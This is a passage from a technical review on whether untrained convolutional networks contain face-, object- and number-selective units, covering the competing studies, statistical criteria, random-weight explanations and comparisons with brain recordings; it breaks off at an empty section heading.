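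Face units were very rare in the first two layers (0.008% and 0.047% of units) and about equally common in the next three (0.49%, 0.53% and 0.58%). Baek and colleagues conclude that face selectivity requires several rounds of filtering and rectification. Another possible reason, which their counts cannot exclude, is that early units have small receptive fields, and at that scale faces and chairs both consist of edges and shading.

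Varying the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value hardly changed the number of face units, as one would expect in ReLU layers.

### What the face units prefer

A unit might prefer faces because it responds to some local detail, such as an eye. To test this, Baek and colleagues showed the face units scrambled faces, in which small patches of the picture change places, and texform faces, which preserve the statistics of the face's texture but not its overall arrangement. The units responded much less to both kinds than to intact faces, and no more than to other objects.

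The lower response to scrambled faces is weak evidence, because a unit counted as a face unit only if it responded less to scrambled faces, and to four other categories, than to faces. Texform faces played no part in the selection, so the lower response to them is more informative. It rules out a preference for face texture alone, but it doesn't establish that the units need a face, since a light oval with dark patches in the right places would also have the required arrangement.

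Baek and colleagues then used two methods to look for the pictures that face units prefer. The first, reverse correlation, presents 2,500 blurred bright and dark spots at random positions and adds them up, each weighted by the unit's response. The sum becomes the starting point for the next round, and 100 rounds yield the preferred image. For face units, this image looked like a crude face. It correlated modestly better with the 200 face pictures than the preferred images of other units did. In the closest comparison, the face unit's image had the higher correlation about 58% of the time.

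The second method, X-Dream, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A genetic algorithm tries 50 lists at a time, keeps the five that excite the unit most, and recombines and mutates them to make the next 50. The generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, so only the target network was untrained. The generator's pictures tend to contain natural-looking structure whichever unit is targeted, and a face-like result is partly due to the training photographs.

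The generator does not always produce faces, however. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022) applied X-Dream to recorded face neurons, and human participants consistently judged the resulting images to be distinct from real faces. The images excited the face neurons strongly, but participants rated them only slightly more face-like than images made for other neurons. In the untrained AlexNet, X-Dream images excited face units far more than face pictures did. A unit that responds most to faces among six categories can therefore respond even more strongly to an image that is not a face.

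Reverse correlation avoids the trained generator but is itself biased towards coarse arrangements of light and dark, because it builds pictures from smooth spots.

### Detecting faces with the selected units

Baek and colleagues trained a support vector machine to decide whether a picture contained a face, using 40 pictures of faces and 40 of other things, none of which had been used to choose the units. A classifier using a single face unit did better than chance, and one using 465 face units did about as well as one using all 43,264 units in the layer. Units with no category preference were useless for the task.

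Units selective for other categories were about as useful as face units. A low response from a horn unit, for example, is evidence for a face when there are only a few alternatives. The test is also easy because the new pictures came from the same set as those used for selection and had the same style and backgrounds.

The set that contained 465 face units also contained 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Baek and colleagues found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Units that preferred gazanias, a daisy-like flower, lost their preference when the picture was scrambled or reduced to texture, as the face units did.

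### Objects from different viewpoints

Cheon and colleagues repeated the search with pictures of nine kinds of object, rendered from three-dimensional models so that they could turn each object to any angle. Untrained AlexNets had, on average, 565 toilet-selective units in Conv5, 339 sofa-selective units and 294 monitor-selective units. The other six kinds (dresser, desk, bed, chair, nightstand and table) averaged 32 units each.

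When the objects were rotated, toilet units continued to prefer toilets within a range of about 105°, so their preference held after a turn of 45° to the side but not after one of 90°. The raw images stayed similar to the front view over a narrower range, so pixel similarity does not fully explain the tolerance.

Some units responded mainly to one view, and a smaller number responded about equally to all five views in a further test. The second group counted as viewpoint-invariant because an analysis of variance found no significant difference between views. This is weak evidence, since a noisy unit can also pass the test. But a readout trained only on the invariant units' responses to front views recognised objects from other angles as well as one trained on all views. A readout of view-specific units did worse when trained only on front views.

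Cheon and colleagues trace the invariance to the weights between the fourth and fifth layers. View-specific units in the fifth layer have larger weights from fourth-layer units that prefer the same view, while invariant units have roughly equal weights from units that prefer different views. They propose that random wiring produces invariance in this way. The weights are independent random draws, so selecting the units that respond to every view also selects those whose weights happen to favour none. The analysis explains how the selected units work, but it gives no reason to expect many of them.

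In one face region of the monkey brain, neurons respond alike to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view. Baek and colleagues reported units with this tuning in untrained networks. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, studied whole layers instead. They measured how much a layer's activity differed between each pair of nine views, arranged the differences in a table, and correlated the table with its mirrored copy.

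In a trained AlexNet, this index for faces was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and jumped to more than 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, fc6. In an untrained AlexNet, the index stayed about the same from layer to layer. The two results are compatible because, among tens of thousands of random units, a few will have two symmetric peaks even if the layer as a whole doesn't treat mirrored views alike. Farzmahdi and colleagues argue that learning to recognise symmetric objects makes the convolutional layers respond to a mirrored picture with a mirrored pattern, and that combining all positions in the next layer then removes the difference.

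### How a random unit comes to prefer faces

Untrained units can respond selectively to faces without any face-specific weights. Each unit computes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs, so it measures an image's position along one random direction in the space of those inputs. If the average face and the average non-face occupy different places in that space, most directions will separate them slightly and a few will separate them well.

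Suppose that faces form one cloud of points and other pictures form another, and that each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let the centres be 10 apart in a space of 400 dimensions. Along the line that joins the centres, the clouds are ten standard deviations apart and do not overlap. A random direction captures only a small part of this distance. If Δ is the vector between the centres and u a random direction of length 1, the separation along u is u·Δ, which is nearly Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation

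‖Δ‖/√400 = 10/20 = 0.5.

A typical unit therefore hardly distinguishes faces from other pictures. A unit responds more strongly to faces by over one standard deviation only if u·Δ exceeds twice its own standard deviation, which happens for 2.3% of directions. A layer the size of Conv5 would have nearly 1,000 units that prefer faces by this margin, and just as many that prefer the other pictures.

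The illustration also explains the detection results. A face unit chosen in this way separates the clouds by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Its direction has a small component along Δ. When many such units are summed, these components add up and the others largely cancel. The sum of 100 such units separates the clouds by almost eight standard deviations, so a readout on a few hundred selected units can match one on the whole layer. Units without a preference have directions nearly perpendicular to Δ and add almost nothing to the separation.

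Baek and colleagues matched the brightness, contrast and size of their images, but the category averages can still differ, because matching these properties doesn't make the average face look like the average chair. The random layers preserve some of this difference, although it fades with depth, as in the kernel theory. The layers may also make the categories easier to tell apart. In Cheon and colleagues' two-dimensional maps of their object pictures, the Conv5 responses clustered by category, but the raw images did not.

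#### Why some categories have more units

A face unit must prefer faces to each of the five other categories. How hard this is depends on where those categories lie. If they share one centre, 10 away from the faces, the share of directions that put faces at least one standard deviation above every other category is still 2.3%. If all six centres are 10 away from one another, a direction that separates faces from chairs may not separate them from horns, and the share falls to about 0.035%. A layer of 43,264 units would have nearly 1,000 face units in the first case and about 15 in the second.

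A category that stands apart from the rest should therefore have more selective units than one with several close neighbours. Baek and colleagues tested a similar idea with the silhouette index, which increases with the distance between class centres and decreases with the spread of a class around its own centre. Across ImageNet classes, the index in Conv5 correlated with the number of selective units (r = 0.585). They found no selective units for classes with an index below 0.036. Cheon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 across their nine kinds of object, of which toilets, sofas and monitors were the most clearly clustered.

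These correlations support the account, but clustering explains only a third to two-fifths of the variation in the number of units. A perfect correlation was unlikely because the clustering index averages over all classes, while a selective unit must respond more strongly to its preferred class than to any other. Baek and colleagues say the classes with many units have simple shapes. They suggest that researchers notice face neurons more often than neurons for other objects because faces have a simple configuration.

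#### Where the illustration is too simple

With 100 dimensions instead of 400 and the same distance between the centres, the standard deviation of u·Δ doubles and 16% of directions exceed the threshold. Real layers have far fewer effective dimensions than units, because their responses vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. In Conv5, the first 140 or so of 3,999 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) contained 75% of the variance in responses to ImageNet pictures.

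The units of a convolutional layer also do not have independent directions, because units in the same channel share a filter. If each unit were selective independently with a probability of 0.58%, the number of selective units would have a standard deviation of about 16 across random networks. The observed standard deviation is 63, about four times as large, so units in the same network tend to become selective together.

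Models without images or convolutions can also contain selective units before learning. *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* (2019) considers a layer of threshold units with random weights and counts how many respond to exactly one of L stimuli. If a unit responds to each stimulus independently with probability p, it responds to exactly one with probability L·p·(1 − p)^(L−1). This probability is largest when the threshold is set so that p = 1/L. With many stimuli, about 37% (1/e) of untrained units are then selective for a single stimulus by chance. Learning raises this share to nearly all units if the inputs have enough dimensions.

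*Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) uses a different kind of model, in which the neurons of one population are connected to each other at random. The model reproduces many features of recordings from mice that had to accumulate evidence for a decision. The alternative explanation for those recordings was that the neurons are connected in a specific pattern.

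### Whether the preference carries over to other images

Neuroscientists are interested in a face unit only if it prefers faces in general. Baek and colleagues tested this with four new sets of faces: 50 unused faces from their own set, 16 from earlier monkey experiments, 50 photographs from a face-recognition collection and 50 computer-generated faces. They showed the last two sets in both colour and greyscale. In every case, the face units responded more to these faces than to non-face images.

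Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, came to the opposite conclusion. They searched AlexNet for units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, using the fLoc pictures and t-tests against every other category. In fc6, 14.6% of units in an untrained network passed, compared with 35.7% in a network that had learned to tell photographs apart without labels. The untrained units had weaker preferences, with a mean t value of 6.6 against 13.4. With 288 pictures per category, these values can be divided by 12 to give differences of roughly 0.55 and 1.1 standard deviations.

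They then showed the selected units a second set of colour pictures, 80 each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects. Only the trained network's units kept their preferences. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle conclude that reliable selectivity requires training.

The 14.6% is far higher than Baek and colleagues' 0.58% because the two searches differed, so neither number is more correct than the other. Prince and colleagues counted units for four categories instead of one, used a more lenient threshold and looked one stage further into the network, at a layer whose units connect to every position in the picture.

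The disagreement about transfer seems to come mostly from the choice of new images. Baek and colleagues' four new sets contained only faces, so the non-face images presumably came from their original set. They therefore tested whether face units still responded more to new faces than to familiar kinds of non-face images. In Prince and colleagues' second set, the faces, the other categories and the style of the pictures all changed at once. Prince and colleagues also compared t values unit by unit, while Baek and colleagues report the responses of face units as a group.

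The random-direction account predicts both results. Suppose that the vector between the face and non-face centres has the same length in a new set of images but is rotated by an angle whose cosine is c. Units selected for a separation above 1 in the first set, where they average 1.2, will average 1.2·c in the second. If the new set closely resembles the old one and c is 0.9, nearly all of them still respond more strongly to faces. If c is 0.3, the average falls to about 0.36 and almost a quarter of the units respond more strongly to the other pictures. This happens because random selection of weights does not favour features that faces share across image sets over those that distinguish faces in one particular set.

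Two studies from 2026 support Prince and colleagues. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, selected face and scene units in an untrained ResNet-50 with one set of images and tested them on two others, the colour set from the 2024 study and fLoc. The preferences did not carry over. In eight trained versions of the same network, units in the final stage kept their preferences on both sets.

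Units from the earlier stages of the trained networks, which respond mainly to simple features, also failed the test. Training therefore fixes the failure to transfer only towards the end of the network.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, tested 20 untrained networks, five each of AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They required t values above 7 in every comparison, a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations by the same conversion. No untrained network had face, body and scene units that met this standard, and several had no selective units at all. When they lowered the threshold to 3, selective units appeared, but their preferences did not consistently hold on new pictures. They state that their results contradict earlier claims about untrained networks.

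Dipani and Ratan Murty's threshold explains part of the contradiction. The average untrained unit that Prince and colleagues selected had a t value of 6.6, which would have fallen just below it. Dipani and Ratan Murty also excluded the fully connected layers, where Prince and colleagues found their 14.6%. The failure to transfer is more serious because lowering the threshold doesn't fix it. "Not consistently" still allows for some random networks whose face units generalise, and no published test has combined Baek and colleagues' own networks and Conv5 units with a complete new set of faces and objects.

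### What training does to the face units

Baek and colleagues also trained their networks on three versions of ImageNet: 500 classes chosen to contain no recognisable faces, the ordinary 1,000 classes, and the ordinary classes plus one made up of the face pictures from their study. They measured the strength of a unit's preference with a face-selectivity index, which is the difference between its mean responses to faces and non-faces divided by the pooled standard deviation of those responses.

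The index fell in the networks trained without faces, as expected from the monkeys raised without them. It also fell with ordinary ImageNet, which contains pictures of people but has no class for faces. Only the networks trained with the extra face class had a higher index than the untrained ones, and they had been trained on the same faces used to measure it. All three kinds of training reduced the number of face units. Pooled over networks, it fell from 4,267 without training to 2,452 with no faces, 3,561 with ordinary ImageNet and 3,585 with the face class. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens strongly tuned units and prunes weakly tuned ones. The readout detected faces better after training with the face class and worse after training without faces.

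This is hard to reconcile with the results of Prince and colleagues, who found that training more than doubled the share of selective units. The choice of layer probably contributes to the difference. In their trained networks, the share of selective units and the strength of their preferences both increased with depth. Conv5 is the last convolutional layer, and the strongest face units may arise in later layers. The absence of a face class does not explain the difference, because their network trained without any labels, and an AlexNet trained on the ordinary 1,000 classes also had selective units.

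The measurement method may also matter. If an untrained unit's preference depends on the particular pictures used, an index computed on those pictures overstates how much the unit responds to faces in general. Training could then lower the index while making the remaining preferences more reliable. Baek and colleagues did not repeat their tests with new sets of faces on the trained networks, so their results can't show whether this happened.

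### Measures of selectivity that disagree

Researchers use several definitions of a face-selective unit. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four of them in VGG-16, a network that had learned both to recognise faces and to classify objects, using the fLoc pictures:

| Measure | A unit is face-selective if | Largest share of units in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Response ratio | it responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other pictures | 20% |
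| d′ | the two means differ by more than 0.65 standard deviations | at most 3% |
| Rank-sum test | it prefers faces to every other category with P below 0.001 | at most 3% |
| t-tests | it prefers faces to every other category after correction for many tests | at most 3% |

Lado and Dobs use the name "face-selectivity index" for the response ratio, whereas Baek and colleagues use it for an index calculated with the formula for d′.

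A unit can pass the ratio test and fail the d′ test, or the reverse. ReLU units often stay at zero for almost all pictures. If such a unit gives a response of 1 for two faces in a hundred and one non-face in a hundred, its average response to faces is double that to other pictures, so it passes the ratio test. Its d′ is only about 0.08, because its response is the same for nearly all pictures. Conversely, a unit with an average response of 10 to faces and 9 to other pictures, and a standard deviation of 1 for both, has a d′ of 1, well above the threshold, but a ratio of only 1.1.

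These measures are all meant to predict which units matter for recognising faces. To test them, Lado and Dobs switched off individual filters and ranked them by how much the network's performance on faces dropped. The response ratio agreed best with this ranking, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.29. When each measure was used to select the same number of filters for reading out a person's identity, however, all four worked about equally well. The choice of measure seems to matter less for a readout than for a claim about what a single filter does.

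They also checked how well the measures agreed with one another in a network before and after training. From the seventh convolutional layer onward, agreement was higher in the trained network, and it increased with depth only there. Whether a unit in an untrained network counts as face-selective therefore depends more on the choice of measure. This would be expected if many random units have small preferences close to the threshold, where a slight change of definition can reclassify them.

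In trained networks, too, the units a search finds depend on the choice of pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that two standard localizers picked out very different units in the same trained networks, whereas in the human brain different localizers find much the same regions. They recommend that anyone reporting selective units in a network repeat the search with a second localizer.

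## Recordings of single units: number

Some neurons in monkeys that have never learned to judge number respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for such units in a convolutional network trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They removed its classification stage and fed 336 pictures of dots to the remaining layers. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed their test for number selectivity.

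Each of these units had a preferred number between 1 and 30, and responded less strongly the further the number of dots was from that number. More than half preferred one or two dots. The average response curves were roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 10 to 12 dots is as large as the step from 20 to 24. Neurons in monkeys show the same pattern. Nasr and colleagues trained a small readout on these units to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

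### What the test requires

A picture with more dots usually also has more white area, more edges and a more crowded layout, so a unit could respond to any of these instead of number. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three sets of pictures. In the standard set, the dots were about the same size whatever their number. The first control set kept the total area and density of the dots constant. In the second, the items had various shapes and, when there were more than four, filled an outline of constant size. Each set had seven pictures for each of 16 numbers, 336 pictures in all. The sample size followed the monkey experiments.

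They then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each unit. This method splits the response to picture k, with number i from set j, into parts:

y_ijk = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij + ε_ijk.

Here μ is the unit's overall average, α_i the effect of number, β_j the effect of the stimulus set, and γ_ij the interaction, meaning any way the effect of number differs between sets. ε_ijk is the scatter among pictures of the same kind. For each effect, the analysis tests whether the averages differ by more than this scatter would produce.

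A unit counted as number-selective if the effect of number was significant (P < 0.01) and neither the effect of set nor the interaction was. The second half of this criterion is unusual because it counts a non-significant result as evidence that the unit's response does not depend on the appearance of the dots. Such a result can also mean that there were too few pictures to detect an effect.

A unit could pass without being selective for number as such. For example, it might measure the total length of edges in the picture. When the number of dots rises from 4 to 16, the edge length quadruples if the dots stay the same size, and doubles if they shrink to keep their total area constant. The unit's response rises with number in both sets, which gives a significant effect of number. The different rates of increase are an interaction, but if the responses scatter widely, seven pictures per combination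 may be too few to detect it.

Chance explains only a small part of the 9.6%. A unit that responds to the pictures at random passes with a probability of about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, just under 1%, so chance alone would produce about 370 such units in this layer.

### Number units without training

Nasr and colleagues attributed the number units to exposure to natural images. The KAIST laboratory that studied face units in untrained networks soon found number units there too. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Jang and colleagues reported units tuned to individual numbers in an AlexNet whose trained weights they had shuffled. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) then reported such units in a randomly initialised network, and reported that a readout could use their responses to compare numbers.

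Other groups also found units that pass the test in random networks. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) drew the weights of Nasr and colleagues' network from a uniform distribution and found that 12.8% of the units passed, more than in the trained version. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) tested networks on pictures with zero to four dots. On average, 16.91% of the units passed in the untrained networks, compared with 10.47% after training on objects.

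Kim and colleagues proposed a mechanism. Some units in the earlier layers respond more strongly as the number of dots grows, and others respond less strongly. A later unit that adds up both kinds with random weights can peak at a number in between. The following invented example has one input of each kind:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising input | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
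| Falling input | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The sum peaks at four dots because the rising input levels off there. Two straight lines would add up to another straight line, with no peak in the middle, so the mechanism requires inputs that vary nonlinearly with the number of dots. Max-pooling could produce such inputs, because once a pooling region contains one strong response, further dots add little.

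Changing the weights moves the peak. If both weights come from the same Gaussian distribution and a ReLU follows, a quarter of the units never respond. Of the rest, about 40% prefer one dot, 33% prefer 32 dots and 27% prefer four. Random mixing thus favours the ends of the range. Nasr and Nieder observed the same in their untrained networks, where too many of the number units preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and a third preferred an empty picture. These units' responses were also much more variable than those in the trained network, with an average standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043.

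Nasr and colleagues had argued against this type of mechanism. In their trained network, units whose response simply rises or falls with number, which they call summation units, made up only 0.5% of the last layer, and switching them off in the last three layers left the tuned units essentially unchanged. But they counted a unit as a summation unit only if it had already passed the test for number selectivity. A unit whose response rises with number but also depends on dot size would fail that test and stay switched on. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that tuned units are built from rising and falling ones.

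### More pictures, fewer number units

Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis of the object-trained network with between 5 and 100 pictures per combination. The share of number-selective units fell from 9.6% with seven pictures to about 2% with 20 and zero with 80. The share also fell quickly in the untrained network, to a negligible level. They concluded that the number units resulted from the small sample and that the claim of a spontaneous number sense was wrong.

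They describe the problem as a mismatch between a few hundred pictures and tens of thousands of units. That can't be the whole explanation, because each unit is tested separately, so the share that passes by chance would be the same in a layer of 100 units. The fall comes from the second half of the criterion, because more pictures make the test more sensitive to every effect, including those that a number-selective unit must not have.

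For example, a unit may be clearly tuned to number but respond slightly more to one stimulus set than to the other two, by 0.2 standard deviations of the scatter in its responses, with no interaction between number and set. By a rough calculation, the analysis has about a 13% chance of detecting this difference with seven pictures per combination, 52% with 20, and over 99% with 80. The unit's chance of counting as number-selective therefore drops from 86% to 48% and then to less than 1%, although its responses are the same in each case.

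However many pictures the experimenters used, a unit whose response did not depend on the stimulus set would pass about 98% of the time, and even a unit that responded at random would pass 1% of the time. A share of zero therefore means that practically every unit in the layer responds differently depending on how the dots are drawn.

Zhang and Wu's next experiment shows that some units can meet such a criterion even with 100 pictures per combination. They trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, using pictures from all three sets. It was right 95.6% of the time on new pictures of the same kind, and 68.4% of its units were number-selective. With 100 pictures per combination, the share was still about 60%. At that sample size, the test detects a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation about two times in three, so most of these units must be even less sensitive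 to the stimulus set. This is plausible because pictures with the same number of dots had the same label in training, whichever set they came from.

When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in dot size by 50%, however, the share of number-selective units fell steadily as they added pictures and reached zero at 100 pictures per combination.

### What the critique refutes

Zhang and Wu's results count against the claim that the object-trained network has "abstract" number units, because its units do not represent number independently of the dots' appearance. The 9.6% also can't be evidence that learning to recognise objects produces number units, because a random network has more of them by the same test.

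Units that drop out when more pictures are used can still be sensitive to number. More pictures make a real effect of number easier to detect, so these units drop out because they also depend on something else. The layer can still carry information about number too. In the experiment with more variable dot sizes, the number-trained network had no number-selective units left by the strictest test, but it still named the right number 64.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 answers. Measuring how much of a unit's variation comes from number and how much from the stimulus set would suit the original question better, because the expected value of this measure hardly changes with the number of pictures.

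The critique also has consequences for neuroscience, because researchers identify number neurons in animals with the same kind of analysis and small samples. A reviewer of Zhang and Wu's NeurIPS paper wondered whether the tuning curves measured in real neurons are relevant to number, since random networks produce similar ones.

In 2021, Nasr and Nieder used the original criterion again without discussing the critique. They used 40 pictures per combination but only five numbers, so each stimulus set had 200 pictures. That is more than the 112 in the original analysis but fewer than the 320 (20 per combination, with 16 numbers) at which Zhang and Wu found 2%. They also added random noise to the outputs of the convolutional units, because an empty picture would otherwise always give the same response. This noise increases the scatter, which makes an effect of the stimulus set harder to detect.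 Their 10.47% and 16.91% are thus compatible with Zhang and Wu's results and do not refute them.

### Tests with more realistic pictures

Another possible objection to Zhang and Wu is that the network was trained on photographs but tested on dots. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) removed this mismatch by training and testing on computer-generated pictures of everyday objects. With 1,000 pictures for each of 16 numbers, only 0.39% of the units in an object-trained network were number-selective, and most of these responded most to pictures containing only one object.

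In a network trained to name the number, the share was even lower, at 0.05%, or 19 units. Yet this network classified number well. Its F1 score, which falls when a class is missed or named wrongly, averaged 0.57 across the test sets, against about 0.06 for guessing. Both shares are below the 1% that random responses would give, so the low counts mainly reflect the sensitivity of the test. The test sets also contained different objects, and we can hardly expect a unit in an object-trained network to ignore that. Brandes and colleagues conclude that networks represent number in the joint activity of many units.

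Other studies support this. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) used pruning to keep only the units most important for behaviour and found that the number-selective ones were not critical to how the network as a whole represents number. Brandes and colleagues cite a finding by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) that a readout of an object-trained network decoded number better after the number-selective units were removed.

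None of these results concerns random weights. The most direct evidence on those comes from the same work by Chapalain and colleagues, *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*. They generated photorealistic scenes in which number, objects and background all varied. Object-trained networks encoded number across these changes. Untrained networks failed to discriminate the numbers, and their responses seemed to follow summary statistics of the scene. Chapalain and colleagues warn against using untrained networks as models of early number abilities. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) also found an advantage for a pre-trained AlexNet over an untrained one and suggests that it comes from learning to separate objects from their background.

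This separation is unnecessary in a dot picture, because the background is blank and all edges and contrast come from the dots. A unit that measures contrast in some random direction will therefore also vary with number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park and Huber, 2022) applies a simple model to such pictures. Fixed filters compare the centre of a small region with its surroundings, and each response is divided by the activity of its neighbours. The sum of these responses follows the number of dots and is largely insensitive to their size and spacing. In a photograph, the background and the texture of the objects would also contribute to the sum.

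Yu, Su and colleagues, in *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded*, add another control missing from the original three sets. They compare units' preferred numbers for isolated dots with those for connected dots, which form fewer separate objects. They used pre-trained VGG16 and AlexNet, so the comparison does not yet cover random weights.

### Number against proportion

Untrained networks can also fail on plain dot pictures if the task is harder. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, began with the original tests on AlexNet. By the usual criterion, 7.7% of the Conv5 units were number-selective in untrained networks and 5.7% in pre-trained ones, although the pre-trained units were more sharply tuned. A linear readout correctly chose the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time with random weights and 85.4% with trained ones.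 In eight variants with other colours and backgrounds, the untrained networks scored between 79.5% and 84.7%, and the trained ones scored 0.9 to 6.4 points higher.

They then used pictures that mixed black and white dots and trained the readout to choose the one with the higher proportion of white. Sometimes the picture with the higher proportion has fewer white dots, as when one picture has two white dots out of three and the other has three out of six. On these pairs the readout scored 49.9% with the untrained network, which is chance, and 60.6% with the pre-trained one. Young children are also near chance when count and proportion conflict, and they improve with age.

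The gap is modest, and a score only on trials where count and proportion conflict can mislead. A network that Cho and colleagues trained on images of pure noise scored 72.5% on those trials, higher than the network trained on photographs. But it scored only 52.3% on trials where count and proportion agreed, compared with 78.9% for the network trained on photographs, and a readout from it estimated neither number nor proportion better than a constant guess.

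Stronger evidence comes from the way whole layers represent the two quantities. Cho and colleagues found the main directions along which a layer's responses change with the total number of dots, and those along which they change with the proportion of white. In all 12 architectures they tested, pre-training increased the angle between the two sets of directions and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of number and proportion. When they increased the overlap in trained networks without changing the average responses, readouts became less accurate. Training without labels and training on computer-generated patterns also separated the two quantities. Training on photographs with shuffled labels left number and proportion less separated than in the untrained network.

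## Comparisons with recordings from brains

The searches for face and number units compared single units with single neurons. Neuroscientists more often compare a layer with a population of neurons, by showing the same pictures to a network and to an animal or a person. Networks trained to recognise objects match the brain recordings well. Their earlier layers best match the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and their later layers best match the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the ventral visual pathway. Many researchers inferred that training gives networks features similar to those the brain has learned. This inference can be tested by making the same comparison with an untrained copy of the network.

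### Two ways to compare a layer with a brain

In regression, experimenters fit a separate linear readout for each recorded neuron to predict its response to a picture from the layer's features. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to pictures not used in the fitting. With functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, the readout predicts the signal of a voxel, a small block of brain tissue.

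The other method, representational similarity analysis, fits no weights. For every pair of pictures, experimenters measure how much the layer's two response patterns differ, usually as one minus their correlation, and put the results in a dissimilarity matrix. They do the same for the brain's responses. The score is the correlation between the two matrices. With 720 pictures, each matrix covers 258,840 distinct pairs.

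The two scores can differ widely for the same layer. Suppose four pictures combine two orientations (a = 1 or −1) with two brightness levels (b = 1 or −1). Two neurons respond with 3a and b, so orientation dominates, and two network units respond with a and 3b, so brightness dominates. Regression predicts both neurons perfectly by multiplying the first unit by 3 and the second by 1/3. In the neurons' responses, pictures that differ only in orientation are 6 apart and pictures that differ only in brightness are 2 apart. In the units' responses, these distances are swapped. Pictures that differ in both ways are 6.3 apart in either case, so the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is only 0.5.

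A high regression score therefore means that a linear readout can extract the neurons' responses from the layer, even if the layer does not emphasise the same differences between pictures as the brain does. Regression favours large untrained layers because a readout on many random features approximates a kernel method, so it can predict any neuron whose responses vary smoothly with the similarities that the random layer preserves. The dissimilarity method uses those similarities without reweighting them.

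Regression scores also depend on factors that have little to do with the brain, including the dimensionality of the features and its ratio to the number of pictures (Farahat, 2025, *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience*).

Noise in the recordings limits how well even a perfect model could do on both kinds of score. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, from how closely repeated measurements agree.

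### Mouse visual cortex

Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in a paper that tests object-recognition networks as models of mouse vision, used regression to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in V1 and three other visual areas of mice. Features from a convolutional network trained to recognise objects predicted the responses better than classical models of visual neurons did, but features from the same network with random weights did equally well. Cadena and colleagues suggested that training on behaviours that matter to mice might produce better features.

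Conwell, Mayo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, asked whether this result depended on the network or the method. They applied both methods to the same recordings using 91 architectures, each with trained and with random weights. From about 59,600 mouse neurons they kept 6,619 whose responses to 118 natural scenes were highly repeatable and did not depend on how fast the mouse was running. For the regression, they reduced each layer to 4,096 random combinations of its features, so that all layers had the same number of predictors. They scored each network by its best layer.

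Under regression, the untrained version matched or beat the trained one in 17 of the 91 architectures. These included AlexNet, all the VGG and DenseNet networks, and nearly all the networks designed to work without normalisation layers. This agrees with Cadena and colleagues' result for a VGG network, but that result did not extend to most other architectures. With dissimilarity matrices, the trained version scored higher in every architecture, and the average gain from training was 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 under regression.

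In the regression results, training brought the largest gains to transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not build up their features through stacked convolutions. Conwell and colleagues infer that untrained networks get their advantage from convolution, not from random features in general.

### Early and late areas in monkeys and humans

In a chapter written with Martin Vinck, Farahat used regression on three sets of recordings from primates. Two came from macaques: 166 neurons in V1, and 168 sites in IT that each picked up several neurons. The third was an fMRI data set from eight people who had each seen between 9,000 and 10,000 photographs. The human areas were two parts of V1 and two later areas on the underside of the brain, VO1 and VO2. For every layer of VGG-16, with trained or random weights, Farahat and Vinck fitted readouts on 80% of the pictures and tested them on the rest. The table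 gives the amount by which training raised the correlation between predicted and actual responses:

| Area | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 0.009 |
| Human V1, ventral part | 0.008 |
| Human V1, dorsal part | 0.012 |
| Macaque IT | 0.132 |
| Human VO1 | 0.138 |
| Human VO2 | 0.176 |

In both species, training made almost no difference in V1 but a large difference in the later areas. ResNet-50, Inception and DenseNet gave similar patterns.

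Farahat and Vinck also trained VGG-16 from scratch on ImageNet and measured the scores after each pass through the images. The score for IT rose more or less steadily. The score for V1 fell markedly after the first pass and recovered only when training had converged. A briefly trained network can therefore predict V1 worse than an untrained one.

### Which parts of the architecture matter

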